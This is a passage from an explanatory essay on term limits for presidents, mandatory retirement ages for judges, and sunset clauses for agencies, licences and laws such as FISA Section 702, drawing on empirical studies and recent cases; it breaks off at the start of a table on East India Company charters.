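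These findings conflict less than they seem to because they cover different periods. The studies of Brazilian mayors and American legislators measure how incumbents behave in their last term, while the study of national elections measures what happens after a successor takes over. The net value of a term limit is therefore any improvement under the new leader minus any losses from neglect or theft in the old leader's last term.

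The effects of turnover also depend on the level of government. A national leader can change trade or monetary policy, which a mayor cannot, and Marx and colleagues found no sign that national turnover harmed the quality of the civil service. A mayor mostly delivers services through employees, so dismissing experienced employees harms those services. If this explanation is right, leadership turnover works better when staff are protected from political replacement.

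None of this measures the full effect of a term limit. Marx and colleagues counted a turnover only when the incumbent candidate or party lost, so replacing a term-limited president with a colleague from the same party counted as continuity. Their comparison may also include some of the harm that limits do, because re-elected presidents are more likely to be serving a last term. They concluded that this was unlikely to account for their results. Nobody can observe how the presidents whom a limit removed on time would have governed if they had stayed.

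### How often presidents try to stay

A term limit corrects nothing if the incumbent can evade it. Versteeg and colleagues identified 234 cases, in 106 countries, in which a president was due to reach a term limit between 2000 and 2018. They used news reports and scholarship to judge whether each president tried to stay. They counted any formal step, such as introducing a constitutional amendment or bringing a court case, as an attempt. Where no proposal became formal, they looked for concrete steps by the president and for public unrest. They included Frederick Chiluba of Zambia, who pushed for an amendment but withdrew it the day before parliament was due to receive it. They left out Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina, whose supporters wanted her to have another term but who took no action herself.

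They found 60 attempts to evade term limits, of which 40 succeeded. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their permitted time tried to extend it, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded. In 46 of the attempts, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election. Six attempts would have benefited a former or future president instead of the current one.

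None of the 60 leaders who tried to evade term limits simply ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues attribute this to how clear the rule is. A government can claim to respect free speech while it jails critics, because people can argue about what free speech requires, but anyone can tell when a second five-year term is over. China's government often violates the constitution's promise of free speech without changing the text, but it amended the constitution in 2018 so that Xi Jinping could stay beyond two terms.

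A president who wants more time therefore needs a legal route. Versteeg and colleagues identified five.

| Main route | How it works | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Remove the limit, add a term or lengthen the term | 40 | 25 |
| New constitution | Start counting terms again from zero | 5 | 5 |
| Courts | Persuade judges that the limit does not apply | 6 | 5 |
| Controlled successor | Leave the office and direct whoever takes it over | 6 | 2 |
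| Delayed election | Cite instability and postpone the vote | 3 | 3 |

The figures in the smaller rows are approximate. Elsewhere in the essay, Versteeg and colleagues count only five attempts to install a controlled successor and put the success rate of delaying elections at about two in three. Some presidents also used more than one route.

### The five routes

Incumbents amend the constitution in two-thirds of the attempts, because this gives them the firmest legal position. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions in 2015 asking parliament to let Paul Kagame run again, and 98.9 per cent of voters then approved an amendment. It limited presidents to two five-year terms but gave Kagame one more seven-year term before the limit applied to him, so he could stay until 2034, after more than three decades in power. Incumbents who get past a term limit may still face an age limit, which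 Uganda's legislature removed for Yoweri Museveni in 2017.

All 16 attempts by presidents to abolish the term limit passed, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add one term failed. This difference probably reflects the strength of the presidents rather than the size of the request. Versteeg and colleagues think that powerful presidents try to abolish the limit, while those less sure of their support ask for one more term.

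Some presidents evade term limits by arguing that terms served under an old constitution do not count under a new one. Bolivia adopted a constitution in 2009 that allowed two consecutive terms, and in 2013 its constitutional court ruled that Evo Morales's first term, from before 2009, did not count toward the limit. This route has never failed in law, but it requires an opportunity to write a new constitution, and the drafters may not do what the president wants. When Robert Mugabe called for a constitutional assembly in Zimbabwe, the new text included a term limit for the first time. In Senegal, Abdoulaye Wade persuaded the constitutional court in 2012 that he could run again, but he lost the election to Macky Sall, partly because voters resented the manoeuvre.

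Courts have set aside clear term limits on surprising grounds. Nicaragua's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the limit violated equality because it applied to presidents but not to legislators. Honduran judges held in 2015 that the limit infringed the human right to political participation. Four articles of Bolivia's constitution contained a limit, but in 2017 the country's tribunal decided that the drafters had never really wanted one and had agreed to it only as a compromise. President Evo Morales needed this ruling to run again because voters had narrowly refused to allow it in a referendum the year before.

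Leaders need a plausible emergency to delay an election, and the excuse usually works for only a year or two. Angola is the exception. José Eduardo dos Santos's term was due to end in 2002, the year a long civil war ended, but he postponed the next presidential election until 2012. By then, a new constitution had restarted the count of his terms.

Presidents who tried to keep power through a successor they could control failed in four of the six attempts. This looks like the easiest route because the president obeys the term limit, but the successor gains the legal authority to appoint, dismiss and command, while the former president can rely only on loyalty. Choosing someone weak enough to control also means passing over stronger colleagues, who then have reason to rebel. Kenya's Daniel arap Moi chose Uhuru Kenyatta in 2002 because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". Senior members of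 Moi's party left, joined the opposition and defeated Kenyatta. Relatives provoke resentment, even though they seem safer. Mugabe's promotion of his wife Grace turned his party against him and led to his removal.

Vladimir Putin succeeded because his situation was unusual. Russia's constitution banned only a third consecutive term, so he could return later. His successor, Dmitry Medvedev, had no electoral experience when he became president in 2008 and owed his victory to Putin's endorsement. Medvedev remained loyal while Putin governed as prime minister, and Putin took the presidency back in 2012. The other success, in Azerbaijan, barely counts as evasion. Heydar Aliyev was dying when his son Ilham became president in 2003, so the handover kept power in the family without extending Heydar's own rule.

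### Why protests stopped more attempts than judges did

Fifteen of the 40 amendment attempts failed. Popular resistance stopped 12, the president's own party stopped two (in Zambia and Nigeria), and a court stopped one.

An amendment is public and usually takes months, so opponents have time to organise, and parties, churches, unions and students who agree on little else can unite against a third term. In Paraguay, Horacio Cartes had majorities in both chambers in 2017 and the support of two former presidents' factions that also wanted re-election. Thousands protested, some of them set fire to the Congress building, and the Catholic Church opposed the change. Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not run. In Burkina Faso, protesters burned the parliament in 2014 and the army forced Blaise Compaoré out after 27 years in power.

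Presidents also misjudge their support. Where criticism is dangerous, people tell pollsters and officials that they approve of the president. The political scientist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. A small protest can then reveal how many others share the protesters' view. In Malawi, an amendment to abolish the term limit fell three votes short of a two-thirds majority in July 2002. President Bakili Muluzi's party concluded that a milder proposal for one extra term would pass. By the end of the year public opinion had turned, and opposition parties that had backed the first proposal refused to back the second, which never left committee.

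Colombia's constitutional court was the only court that stopped an amendment. It had allowed Álvaro Uribe a second term in 2005, but in 2010 it rejected a referendum on a third, partly because it thought the change would replace the constitution instead of amending it. Uribe left office, although some reports put his approval near 90 per cent. Niger's court tried to block a similar referendum in 2009, but Mamadou Tandja dissolved the court, appointed new judges, won the referendum and stayed until a coup removed him the following year. Judges more often help the incumbent, and courts played some part in 30 per cent of the successful attempts to evade term limits.

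Versteeg and colleagues conclude that defenders of term limits should build broad coalitions and not rely on courts. Their count of 60 attempts supports this only in part. Presidents who control their judges are the most likely to ask them for a favourable ruling, so the sample contains many courts that were not independent. An independent court may deter a president from trying at all, and the count excludes such cases. Mass protest is also dangerous. One protester died in Paraguay, and dozens of people died in Cameroon in 2008 when Paul Biya used force against riots and then had the limit removed anyway.

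It is hard to estimate how well term limits work, because some of the two-thirds of presidents who left on time might have left without a rule. The US Constitution set no limit until 1951, but American presidents followed George Washington's example of leaving after two terms until Franklin Roosevelt broke with it in 1940. Versteeg and colleagues decline to estimate how many departures the limits themselves caused.

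### Later cases and the design of limits

Presidents still use these routes. In Côte d'Ivoire, Alassane Ouattara won a fourth term in October 2025 after arguing that the 2016 constitution had restarted his term count. In Togo, the legislature adopted a constitution in 2024 that made the presidency largely ceremonial and moved executive power to a president of the council of ministers, a post without a term limit. Faure Gnassingbé, who had been president since 2005, took that post in May 2025.

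El Salvador's leaders evaded term limits through both a court ruling and constitutional amendments. Nayib Bukele's allies in the legislature replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber in 2021, and the new judges soon allowed him to seek a second consecutive term, which he won in 2024. In January 2025 the legislature removed the requirement that a newly elected legislature confirm any amendment. That July it abolished the limit on presidential terms and lengthened the term from five years to six. Norway, by contrast, still requires an election between the proposal of an amendment and the vote on it.

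Courts have also blocked some attempts to evade limits. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2021 that nobody has a human right to indefinite re-election, which undercut the argument that judges in Honduras, Nicaragua and Bolivia had used against term limits. Bolivia's tribunal reversed its position in 2023, and Morales could not run in 2025. In Senegal, Macky Sall, who had defeated Wade in 2012 after campaigning for a two-term limit, postponed the election due in February 2024. The Constitutional Council annulled the delay, and the opposition candidate won the vote in March.

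Some scholars look for rules that presidents would accept more readily. In *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (2011), Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins propose that a term limit works as a default rule, which a sufficiently popular president can overcome only by showing that the support exists. They found that executives in well-established democracies obey limits remarkably often, and they think that no alternative would fully replace a limit, partly because a clear rule is easier to enforce.

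If a term limit is a default, the procedure for changing it determines how much support a president must show. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) examines how compliance with presidential term limits depends on whether the two chambers of a legislature vote on an amendment jointly or separately. Suppose a president's party holds 250 of 300 seats in the lower house and 40 of 100 in the senate, and an amendment needs a two-thirds majority. In a joint vote the party has 290 of 400 seats, or 72.5 per cent, which is enough to remove the limit. If the chambers vote separately, the senate can block the amendment.

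Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, recommend banning consecutive re-election but allowing a later return. They argue that a president who could come back is more likely to leave, and that other parties can grow stronger in the meantime. Putin's return shows the weakness of this design, since the chance to come back made Medvedev useful to him. The argument depends on whether the new president gains real control during the gap, which is more likely if they come from a rival party than if they are a subordinate chosen by the outgoing president.

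The American limit has a different kind of gap. The Twenty-Second Amendment bars anyone from being *elected* president more than twice, but it does not rule out reaching the office by succession. In 2008 the legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar suggested that two running mates could take turns as president and vice president, so that one person might hold power for up to 16 years. The Twelfth Amendment bars anyone ineligible for the presidency from becoming vice president, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers a person who can no longer be elected president. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) examines such loopholes, after the Trump Organization sold "Trump 2028" merchandise and President Donald Trump suggested that he was open to a third term.

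## Mandatory retirement ages: the evidence from judges

A term limit counts the years someone has held an office, while a mandatory retirement age counts the years someone has lived. If judges must retire at 70, one who joins a court at 45 can stay for 25 years and one who joins at 65 for only five. The rule therefore does little to stop people from entrenching themselves. Its supporters expect that abilities will decline at some point in old age, and they want people to leave before the decline does much harm. (Whether AI agents decline with use is a separate question.)

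### Why set an age instead of assessing each person

The best-known economic argument for retirement ages does not depend on older workers becoming less productive. Edward Lazear made it in 1979, and Neumark and Stock (1999) restate it in *Age Discrimination Laws and Labor Market Efficiency*. In Lazear's model, firms pay young workers less than they produce and older workers more, so that workers have something to lose if they are caught shirking. Suppose a worker produces $60,000 a year for 40 years, earning $50,000 a year in the first half and $70,000 in the second. Ignoring interest, total pay equals total output. But a worker who values a year of free time at $65,000 will want to stay at the end, even though another year of work produces only $60,000. Each extra year costs the firm $10,000, so both sides gain from agreeing on an end date at the start.

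This argument fits judges badly, because courts do not pay older judges more for the same work. It is also disputed for other workers. Neumark and Stock found that in American states that banned age discrimination, earnings rose more steeply with age for people who entered the labour market after the ban. This suggests the bans encouraged deferred pay, perhaps because they stopped firms from breaking the bargain by dismissing expensive older workers early. Firms could still use pensions to induce people to leave at a chosen age.

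The stronger argument for judges is that a retirement date agreed in advance means nobody has to decide whether a particular judge is still fit to serve. But it removes people who are still good at their jobs, and it treats them differently because of their age. Federal law forbids most American employers to dismiss anyone aged 40 or over because of their age. Missouri's constitution nevertheless makes most state judges retire at 70. Two of them, Ellis Gregory and Anthony Nugent, sued Governor John Ashcroft and lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991).

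The federal law on age discrimination does not cover elected officials or appointees "on the policymaking level", and the court found it unclear whether judges were such appointees. It held that Congress must make its intent unmistakable before a federal law overrides a state's choice of qualifications for its most important officials. The judges also argued that the rule denied them equal protection of the laws. Courts examine distinctions based on age less strictly than those based on race, so Missouri needed only a rational reason for the rule.

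In Gregory v. Ashcroft (1991), the US Supreme Court found several reasons why Missouri could require judges to retire at 70. Judges do not always retire when they should, and impeachment is humiliating and slow. Elections are a weak check because few voters watch judges at work or read their opinions. Missouri's supreme court judges also serve 12-year terms, compared with four years for the governor, and most judges run unopposed when voters decide whether to keep them. Missouri's supreme court had said in 1978 that a fixed age avoids "tedious and often perplexing decisions" about which older judges remain fit.

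The U.S. Supreme Court also admitted how little it knew about decline with age. It wrote that it was "probably not true" that most judges deteriorate significantly by 70. It ruled that a state may set a mandatory retirement age for judges, but did not decide whether a state should.

Assessing judges individually would be more accurate than an age limit. If 10 of 100 judges aged 70 had declined badly, a test that caught eight of them and wrongly failed one in ten of the others would remove 17 judges, nine of them able. The age limit would remove all 100, including 90 able ones. The case for the limit therefore has to rest on its other advantages. Under testing, the nine able judges would leave with a public finding of incompetence, and a governor who disliked a judge's rulings might press for a test. A fixed date also makes it harder for judges to time their departure so that a sympathetic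 governor picks the successor. These advantages matter most where outsiders cannot easily see poor work and where independence is valuable. The court made a similar point to explain why Missouri could retire its judges at 70 but not its other employees, whose decline is easier to notice.

### What happened when states adopted a limit

State supreme courts are an unusually good place to study the effects of a retirement age, because the job changed little over decades and judges leave a written record of nearly all their work. In *Mandatory Retirement for Judges Improved the Performance of U.S. State Supreme Courts* (2022; journal version 2024), Ash and MacLeod collected these courts' opinions from 1947 to 1994, citations to those opinions up to 2012, and biographies of 1,558 judges. In 1947, 17 states had a retirement age for judges. By 1994 another 14 had adopted one, at 70, 72 or 75.

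They measured a court's performance by its positive citations, meaning the number of times later judges cited its opinions with approval. They then compared each court's record in the eight years before the reform with the eight years after, using the equation

log(citations) = court effect + year effect + ρ × (limit in force) + controls + error.

As in the study of state legislators, the first two terms remove permanent differences and shared trends. If citations rose by 38 per cent in a state that adopted a limit and by 10 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect of the limit would be about 25 per cent, since 1.38/1.10 is about 1.25.

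After courts adopted a mandatory retirement age, the average age of their judges fell by two to four years. Positive citations rose by about 25 to 30 per cent, with estimates ranging from about 20 to 39 per cent depending on the controls. Before the change, these courts had followed the same trend as the others. The gain grew to about 37 per cent in the seventh year. The courts published more opinions from the same number of cases, and each opinion probably drew more citations too, though that estimate is less precise.

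A legislature may adopt a retirement age because it dislikes a court's decisions, or while making other changes that affect the court. Ash and MacLeod concede that treating the timing of these reforms as unrelated to everything else is a strong assumption. The effect remained after they controlled for other court rules and for whether a state had an intermediate appeals court.

### Why the gain exceeded the effect of age

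Younger judges attracted more citations than older colleagues on the same court in the same year. A judge's citations peaked at about age 47 or 48, while the median judge was 61. But the difference was only about 1 per cent per year of age, so a court whose average age fell by four years should have gained about 4 per cent in citations. Ash and MacLeod's less cautious calculation gives 8 per cent, because the oldest part of the bench became about five years younger and each extra year at those ages goes with about 1.6 per cent fewer citations. That is a third of the 24 per cent they took as the effect of the reform. The comparison is not conclusive, because the margin of error around the 24 per cent extends down to about 10 per cent.

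Part of the remaining gain may come from retired judges who returned, since in many states the chief justice can invite a retired judge back to hear some cases. Ash and MacLeod found that judges who stayed to a greater age tended to be cited more, and that this pattern was stronger in courts with a retirement age. However, the gains were no larger in states with formal schemes for returning judges, which counts against this explanation. Where judges can return, a retirement age still leaves room for individual assessment. The court loses a strong judge unless the chief justice invites them back, whereas without the limit it keeps a weak judge unless someone proves them unfit.

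Most surprisingly, citations also rose for the judges who stayed. Ash and MacLeod compared the same judges before and after the reform and found a gain roughly half to two-thirds as large as the whole court's. They suggest that younger judges may have been quietly helping older ones with their work, or that the court may have divided the writing of opinions equally and kept the number low enough for its slowest members.

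The second explanation can produce a large effect. Suppose five of a court's seven judges can write 30 opinions a year and the other two can write only 20. If they share the work equally, each judge writes 20 and the court produces 140. If the two slower judges retire and faster ones replace them, the court can produce 210. Of the 70 extra opinions, 50 come from the five judges who stayed. The data fit this account, since judges of all ages wrote about the same number of opinions and output rose without a rise in total caseload, but nobody observed the courts deciding how to divide their work.

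Incumbents can therefore hold back close colleagues as well as outsiders, whereas the star scientists held back only outsiders. This may be because judges must share their work with colleagues they cannot choose.

This evidence gives little support to Alexander Hamilton's worry about lost experience. The reforms cut judges' average time on the court by about a year and a half, but experience made no measurable difference to citations once Ash and MacLeod controlled for age.

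### What citations cannot show

A citation shows that a later judge found an opinion useful or had to follow it, not that the opinion was right. Judges may cite a badly mistaken ruling on a common kind of dispute for decades. Courts in the same state are bound by their supreme court's rulings, so Ash and MacLeod also counted citations from other states, where judges are free to ignore those rulings. Out-of-state citations rose by about 20 per cent. This makes it more likely that the opinions had become more persuasive, but a mistaken opinion can also persuade judges in other states.

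The U.S. Supreme Court overruled these courts no more or less often after the reforms than before. This is the closest thing to a test of correctness, but it is a weak one because the Court reviews state rulings only in the rare cases that depend on federal law. Judges also dissented more often after the reforms, which could mean that they caught more of each other's mistakes or only that they agreed less. The study is good evidence that a retirement age can make a court more productive and influential, but it does not show whether the law contained fewer errors.

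### Professors after compulsory retirement ended

American universities are the reverse case, since they lost the power to retire professors at a fixed age in 1994. Epstein and MacLane, a law professor and an emeritus mathematician at the University of Chicago, had argued in 1991 for keeping mandatory retirement. Orley Ashenfelter and David Card found in 2002 that ending it significantly increased the share of older professors. They did not observe how productive those professors were, so their result shows that the rule had reduced the number of older professors but not whether it had benefited universities. A later study of law schools by Daniel Ho and colleagues linked the end of the rule to slower growth in faculty diversity, as older professors stayed on.

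Neumark and Stock review research finding that mandatory retirement ages had made little difference for most other workers. The people who stay like their work and cannot easily be dismissed, which describes professors and judges better than most employees.

### Who can change the limit

As of 2025, 31 states and the District of Columbia had retirement ages for judges, according to Ballotpedia's *Louisiana Increase Judicial Retirement Age to 75 Years Amendment (May 2026)*. Sixteen states set the age at 70, eight at 75, and Vermont at 90. Ballotpedia found that about one in four retirements from state supreme courts between 2019 and 2021 was compulsory. The limits can also remove many judges at once. In 2019, almost 40 per cent of Minnesota's judges were at or near the limit, according to Raftery's *Judicial Retirement on the Ballot* (2026).

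Longer lives have prompted many attempts to raise judges' retirement ages, but voters have usually rejected the increases. Raftery cites a review by the law professor Francis Shen, who found no neuroscientific research that supports any particular cutoff.

| State and year | Proposed change | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 2016 | Abolish the limit of 75 | Voters | Failed, 37% in favour |
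| Pennsylvania, 2016 | 70 to 75 | Voters | Passed, 51% |
| Florida, 2018 | 70 to 75, in a package with victims' rights | Voters | Passed, 62% |
| Wyoming, 2022 | 70 to 75 | Voters | Failed, 40% |
| Texas, 2023 | 75 to 79 | Voters | Failed, 37% |
| New Hampshire, 2024 | 70 to 75 | Voters, by two-thirds | Failed, 65.6% |
| Virginia, 2015 and 2016 | 70 to 73 | Legislature | Passed |
| Iowa, 2025 | 72 to 78 | Legislature | Passed |

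Pennsylvania's measure passed narrowly, perhaps partly because of its wording. An earlier version, which told voters that the existing retirement age was 70, seemed likely to fail. The version that passed asked only whether judges should retire at 75, and some voters may have thought they were introducing a retirement age.

On 16 May 2026, Louisiana voters rejected a proposal to raise the mandatory retirement age for judges from 70 to 75. The vote was 618,183 to 188,782, or 76.6 per cent to 23.4, according to the Louisiana House's *Amendments to the Louisiana Constitution of 1974* (2007, since updated). The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 219 (HB 63)* (2025) gives the date of the vote as 18 April. Legislators had approved the final text by 95 to 1 and 31 to 3. WBRZ's *Louisiana voters reject teacher pay raises, judicial retirement, other amendments* (2026) reported that supporters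 wanted to keep experienced judges, while opponents said the change would amount to lifetime terms.

Voters rejected all five amendments on the ballot that day, so the result may partly reflect a general mood against the amendments. Some legislators blamed the number of proposals or said voters had not understood them (Thomas, *Legislators discuss reason for amendment failures*, 2026). But the judges' measure did much worse than three of the other four, which won between 34 and 42 per cent in the near-final count (WRKF, *May 16 election results*, 2026). Louisiana's voters had also rejected raising the retirement age in 1995 and abolishing it in 2014.

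Presidents who want to escape a term limit often control the legislature or the courts that can lift it. Judges in most of these states need voters' consent to raise the retirement age, and voters gain little from letting them stay. Judges can also challenge the age limit in court, but a group in New York who did so lost at trial in November 2025 and on appeal in March 2026.

Federal judges have no retirement age, and Ash and MacLeod think imposing one would probably require a constitutional amendment. The best-known recent proposal for the U.S. Supreme Court, made by President Joe Biden in July 2024, would instead set 18-year terms, with a new justice every two years. Congress had not adopted it when he left office, and justices still serve for life.

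Under an age limit of 70, a president who wants lasting influence has an incentive to appoint a 45-year-old, who can serve 25 years, over a more experienced 60-year-old, who can serve ten. Under 18-year terms, the younger candidate's advantage largely disappears, and each president gets two appointments per four-year term. But a justice who joined at 65 could serve until 83, so fixed terms alone protect less against decline than an age limit does. Ash and MacLeod suggest that term limits could replace a retirement age or work alongside one.

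## Sunset clauses and expiring charters

A law or agency that reaches its sunset date ends unless the legislature renews it, whereas a judge who retires at 70 is replaced. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976. Texas followed in 1977, after scandals damaged public trust in government, and 34 more states later adopted some version, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission, which runs the Texas process.

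### How an agency reaches its end date

The Texas procedure has five steps.

1. *End date.* A statute gives each agency a date on which it will cease to exist, usually 12 years after its last renewal.
2. *Staff review.* The agency reports on its own problems. The commission's staff of about 30 then spend three to eight months interviewing officials, collecting complaints and comparing other states. They start by asking whether Texas still needs the agency at all.
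3. *Hearing and recommendation.* The commission has ten legislators and two members of the public. It holds a public hearing, and about a month later it votes on whether to continue, merge or abolish the agency and what to change.
4. *Renewal bill.* The recommendations become a bill, which must pass like any other. If it fails, the agency expires.
5. *Winding-up.* The agency keeps its full powers for one more year, then hands over its property and records.

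The commission reviews agencies created by the state constitution but cannot let them expire. Most courts and universities are outside the process.

Colorado's Department of Regulatory Agencies carries out the state's sunset reviews. It also conducts "sunrise" reviews, in which it considers whether the state should start licensing an occupation. Proposals for new licences therefore face some of the same questions as existing ones.

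### How often a review ends anything

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Of these, 42 ended an agency or programme outright, or about one in 14. Another 54 ended the organisation but moved its work elsewhere, as happened to the Texas Lottery Commission in 2025. Reviewers had found the commission passive and without a clear plan, and the legislature declined to pass its renewal bill. The state's licensing department now runs the lottery.

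Most reviews change an agency but leave it in place. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80 per cent of the commission's recommended changes to the law. The commission estimates that it has produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on it. That averages less than $30 million a year, in a state that now spends more than $150 billion a year.

Occupational licences are a harder test of sunset clauses, because licence holders have a strong interest in keeping them. In *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, Thornton and Timmons (2015) searched 40 years of state records and found only eight cases in which a state stopped requiring a licence. In four of them, supporters soon tried to bring the licence back. Courts ended two of the eight licences, and Thornton and Timmons credit sunset reviews with ending only two others, Colorado's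 licences for funeral directors in 1981 and for egg candlers, who check eggs against a light, in 1994.

Reviewers seldom recommend ending a licence, and legislatures usually ignore them when they do. Hawaii's auditor advised the state at least three times to stop licensing barbers and beauty workers, and legislators kept the licences each time. In 1982, 1992 and 2012, Maryland's reviewers recommended ending the licence for foresters.

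Thornton and Timmons explain this partly with an argument from the economist Milton Friedman. Suppose ending a licence would cost 1,000 barbers $5,000 a year each and save a million customers $6 each. The customers would gain $6 million and the barbers would lose $5 million, but only the barbers would have enough at stake to attend the hearing. Licence fees also pay for the licensing boards, so a legislature saves little by closing them.

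Another cause is that new licences usually exempt people already in the job. Their pay rises slowly because the licence makes it harder for newcomers to enter, but it would fall quickly if the licence ended and competitors arrived. They therefore fight harder to keep the licence than they fought to get it.

About half of the states that passed sunset laws had repealed or suspended them by 2015, and many others had cut the number of reviews, largely because reviews take so much of legislators' time. However, Texas has since ended more licences than Thornton and Timmons's count would suggest. The commission reports that in the two legislative sessions before 2025, its reviews eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 people and businesses. These covered low-risk work such as training guard dogs or selling cemetery plots, and the holders probably had weaker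 lobbies than barbers do.

Ending a licensing requirement can also be a mistake. Colorado decided in 2024 to license funeral directors again, after investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in Penrose. The state had also done little to inspect funeral homes, so the lack of licensing may not have been the cause.

### What an end date does to bargaining

A sunset clause can matter even if nothing ever expires. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) examines how an end date affects bargaining. A temporary law is easier to pass because doubters know they will get another vote, but its supporters must win again at every deadline to keep it. The later legislature gains power over the earlier one and also learns from experience, which is useful when the original problem was new and nobody knew how long it would last.

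One of Gersen's cases is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed to share their losses for three years. Insurers knew far more than legislators about whether they could manage without the subsidy. Because they had to ask for an extension, the end date gave them a reason to produce evidence, but also a reason to produce only the evidence that supported extending it. Congress renewed the programme in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. Kysar (2011), a legal scholar, doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

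The deadline also helps people who want to pass other measures. Suppose a legislator values an agency at 10 and an unrelated proposal at −6. If the agency is permanent, the legislator votes against the proposal. But if the agency is about to expire and its renewal bill includes the proposal, the legislator votes for the bill, because the package is worth 4 and letting the agency expire is worth 0. Reformers can likewise attach improvements that would never pass alone.

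In 2017 Dan Patrick, who presides over the Texas Senate, held back a bill to renew the state medical board and several other agencies because he wanted to force a special session on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. Legislators met, renewed the agencies and did not pass the bathroom bill. According to the Texas Comptroller, the failure of a bill to renew the transport department had also led to a special session in 2009.

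The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests use these "must pass" bills to enlarge government. It wants to limit the commission to cutting agencies and laws. That would remove an opening for lobbyists, but it would also end the revisions that make up most of the commission's work.

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) describes sunset laws as a key tool for legislatures in bargaining with governors and agencies that often dominate state government. An agency that needs a renewal bill has good reason to answer legislators' questions in the years before the bill comes up.

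### Rules that expire in bulk

Some states apply sunsets to agencies' regulations as well as to the agencies themselves. The Cicero Institute's *Regulatory Sunset Policy Memo* proposes that each rule lapse after 5, 10 or 15 years unless the agency repeats the full rule-making process. The agency would have to show, using data gathered while the rule was in force, that the rule's benefits justified its costs. The memo's main argument is that this shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to keep the rule.

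In Utah, every regulation lapses after a year unless the legislature renews it, but the legislature renews them in a single bill that lists only the exceptions. To end a rule, someone still has to single it out and justify dropping it, as if it had no expiry date. The Cicero Institute itself calls this version "neutered".

Idaho also used to renew all its rules in a single annual bill. In 2019 its legislature adjourned without passing the bill, so the whole rule book was due to lapse that summer. Governor Brad Little reissued the rules he wanted and began simplifying or dropping others. The Cicero Institute says Idaho eliminated or simplified 75 per cent of its rules and restrictions, and it credits sunset provisions. The episode is weak evidence for scheduled review, since the expiry resulted from the legislature's failure to pass the bill. It also let the governor, rather than the legislature,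 choose which rules to keep.

In 2026 a Montana subcommittee considering how the state should review occupational licences recommended against automatically repealing existing ones. Under the Montana Licensing Reform Task Force's *Recommendation for Sunset Review Process*, a legislative committee would review every board and licence at least once every ten years, but boards and licences would continue unless the legislature changed the law. Members wanted regular oversight on a predictable timetable without the instability that automatic repeal could cause. They also thought reviews would help legislators understand the boards. One concern was that licence holders might end up paying for the reviews through their fees.

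Any new type of licence, however, would end after four years unless the legislature continued it. This split makes sense. People who already hold a licence have spent money and years on training, so uncertainty about its future would hurt them much as James Madison feared it would hurt landowners. Fewer people depend on a four-year-old licence, and the exemption for existing workers means that their pay has barely begun to rise. Opponents therefore have a better chance of ending it then than 20 years later. The risk in Montana's plan is that the legislature can ignore a committee's advice on older licences, as happened in Hawaii and Maryland.

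### A surveillance power that lapsed

In 2008 Congress enacted Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allowed American agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The collection includes Americans' calls and messages to those foreigners, and critics want officials to get a warrant before searching for an American's messages. Congress gave the law an automatic repeal date and set a new one at each renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that when Congress has amended the law, it has generally done so at these renewals. This suggests that the repeal dates led Congress to revise the law, though they never ended it.

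Under the 2024 renewal, the surveillance power was due to expire on 20 April 2026. In mid-April the House rejected both a five-year renewal and the 18-month one that President Donald Trump had demanded, and Congress extended the power only to 30 April (Michigan Public, 2026). A three-year renewal then failed because its House supporters had included a ban on a central bank digital currency, and the Senate majority leader would not accept the ban (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). Congress extended the power again, to 12 June, with the House voting 261 to 111 in favour (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

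Senator Ron Wyden used that deadline to press for publication of a secret court's latest ruling on the programme. Two leaders of the Senate intelligence committee formally asked the administration to publish it within 15 days. Nearly eight weeks later, the administration had apparently still not published it.

Congress did not act a third time. Democrats turned against an extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies (CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026)). Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June, although the government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it (Michigan Public (2026)).

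Collection under Section 702 continued after its repeal because a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that the court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, a month before the original deadline. Once the orders expire, the government will generally need to show a court probable cause for each target.

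The last day of collection under the surveillance law is 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Congress had still not renewed the law by 20 November. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress, with its Democratic majorities, took over. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Wyden and other critics refused to support renewal without major changes.

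The transition clause let the government secure nine months of surveillance beyond the repeal. But it also made refusing renewal safer for legislators, since nobody could blame them for an intelligence failure the day after the repeal. Members who wanted a warrant rule could hold out, and the dispute became a negotiation over terms. They will lose most of that advantage if the renewal is attached to a defence bill that nearly everyone wants.

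### Charters that took something away each time

For centuries British governments granted trading companies charters with end dates. The East India Company began in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, and by the late eighteenth century it also governed large parts of India. Four acts of Parliament then renewed its charter, and each removed some of its powers or privileges.

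| Act | New term | What the company lost | What it kept |
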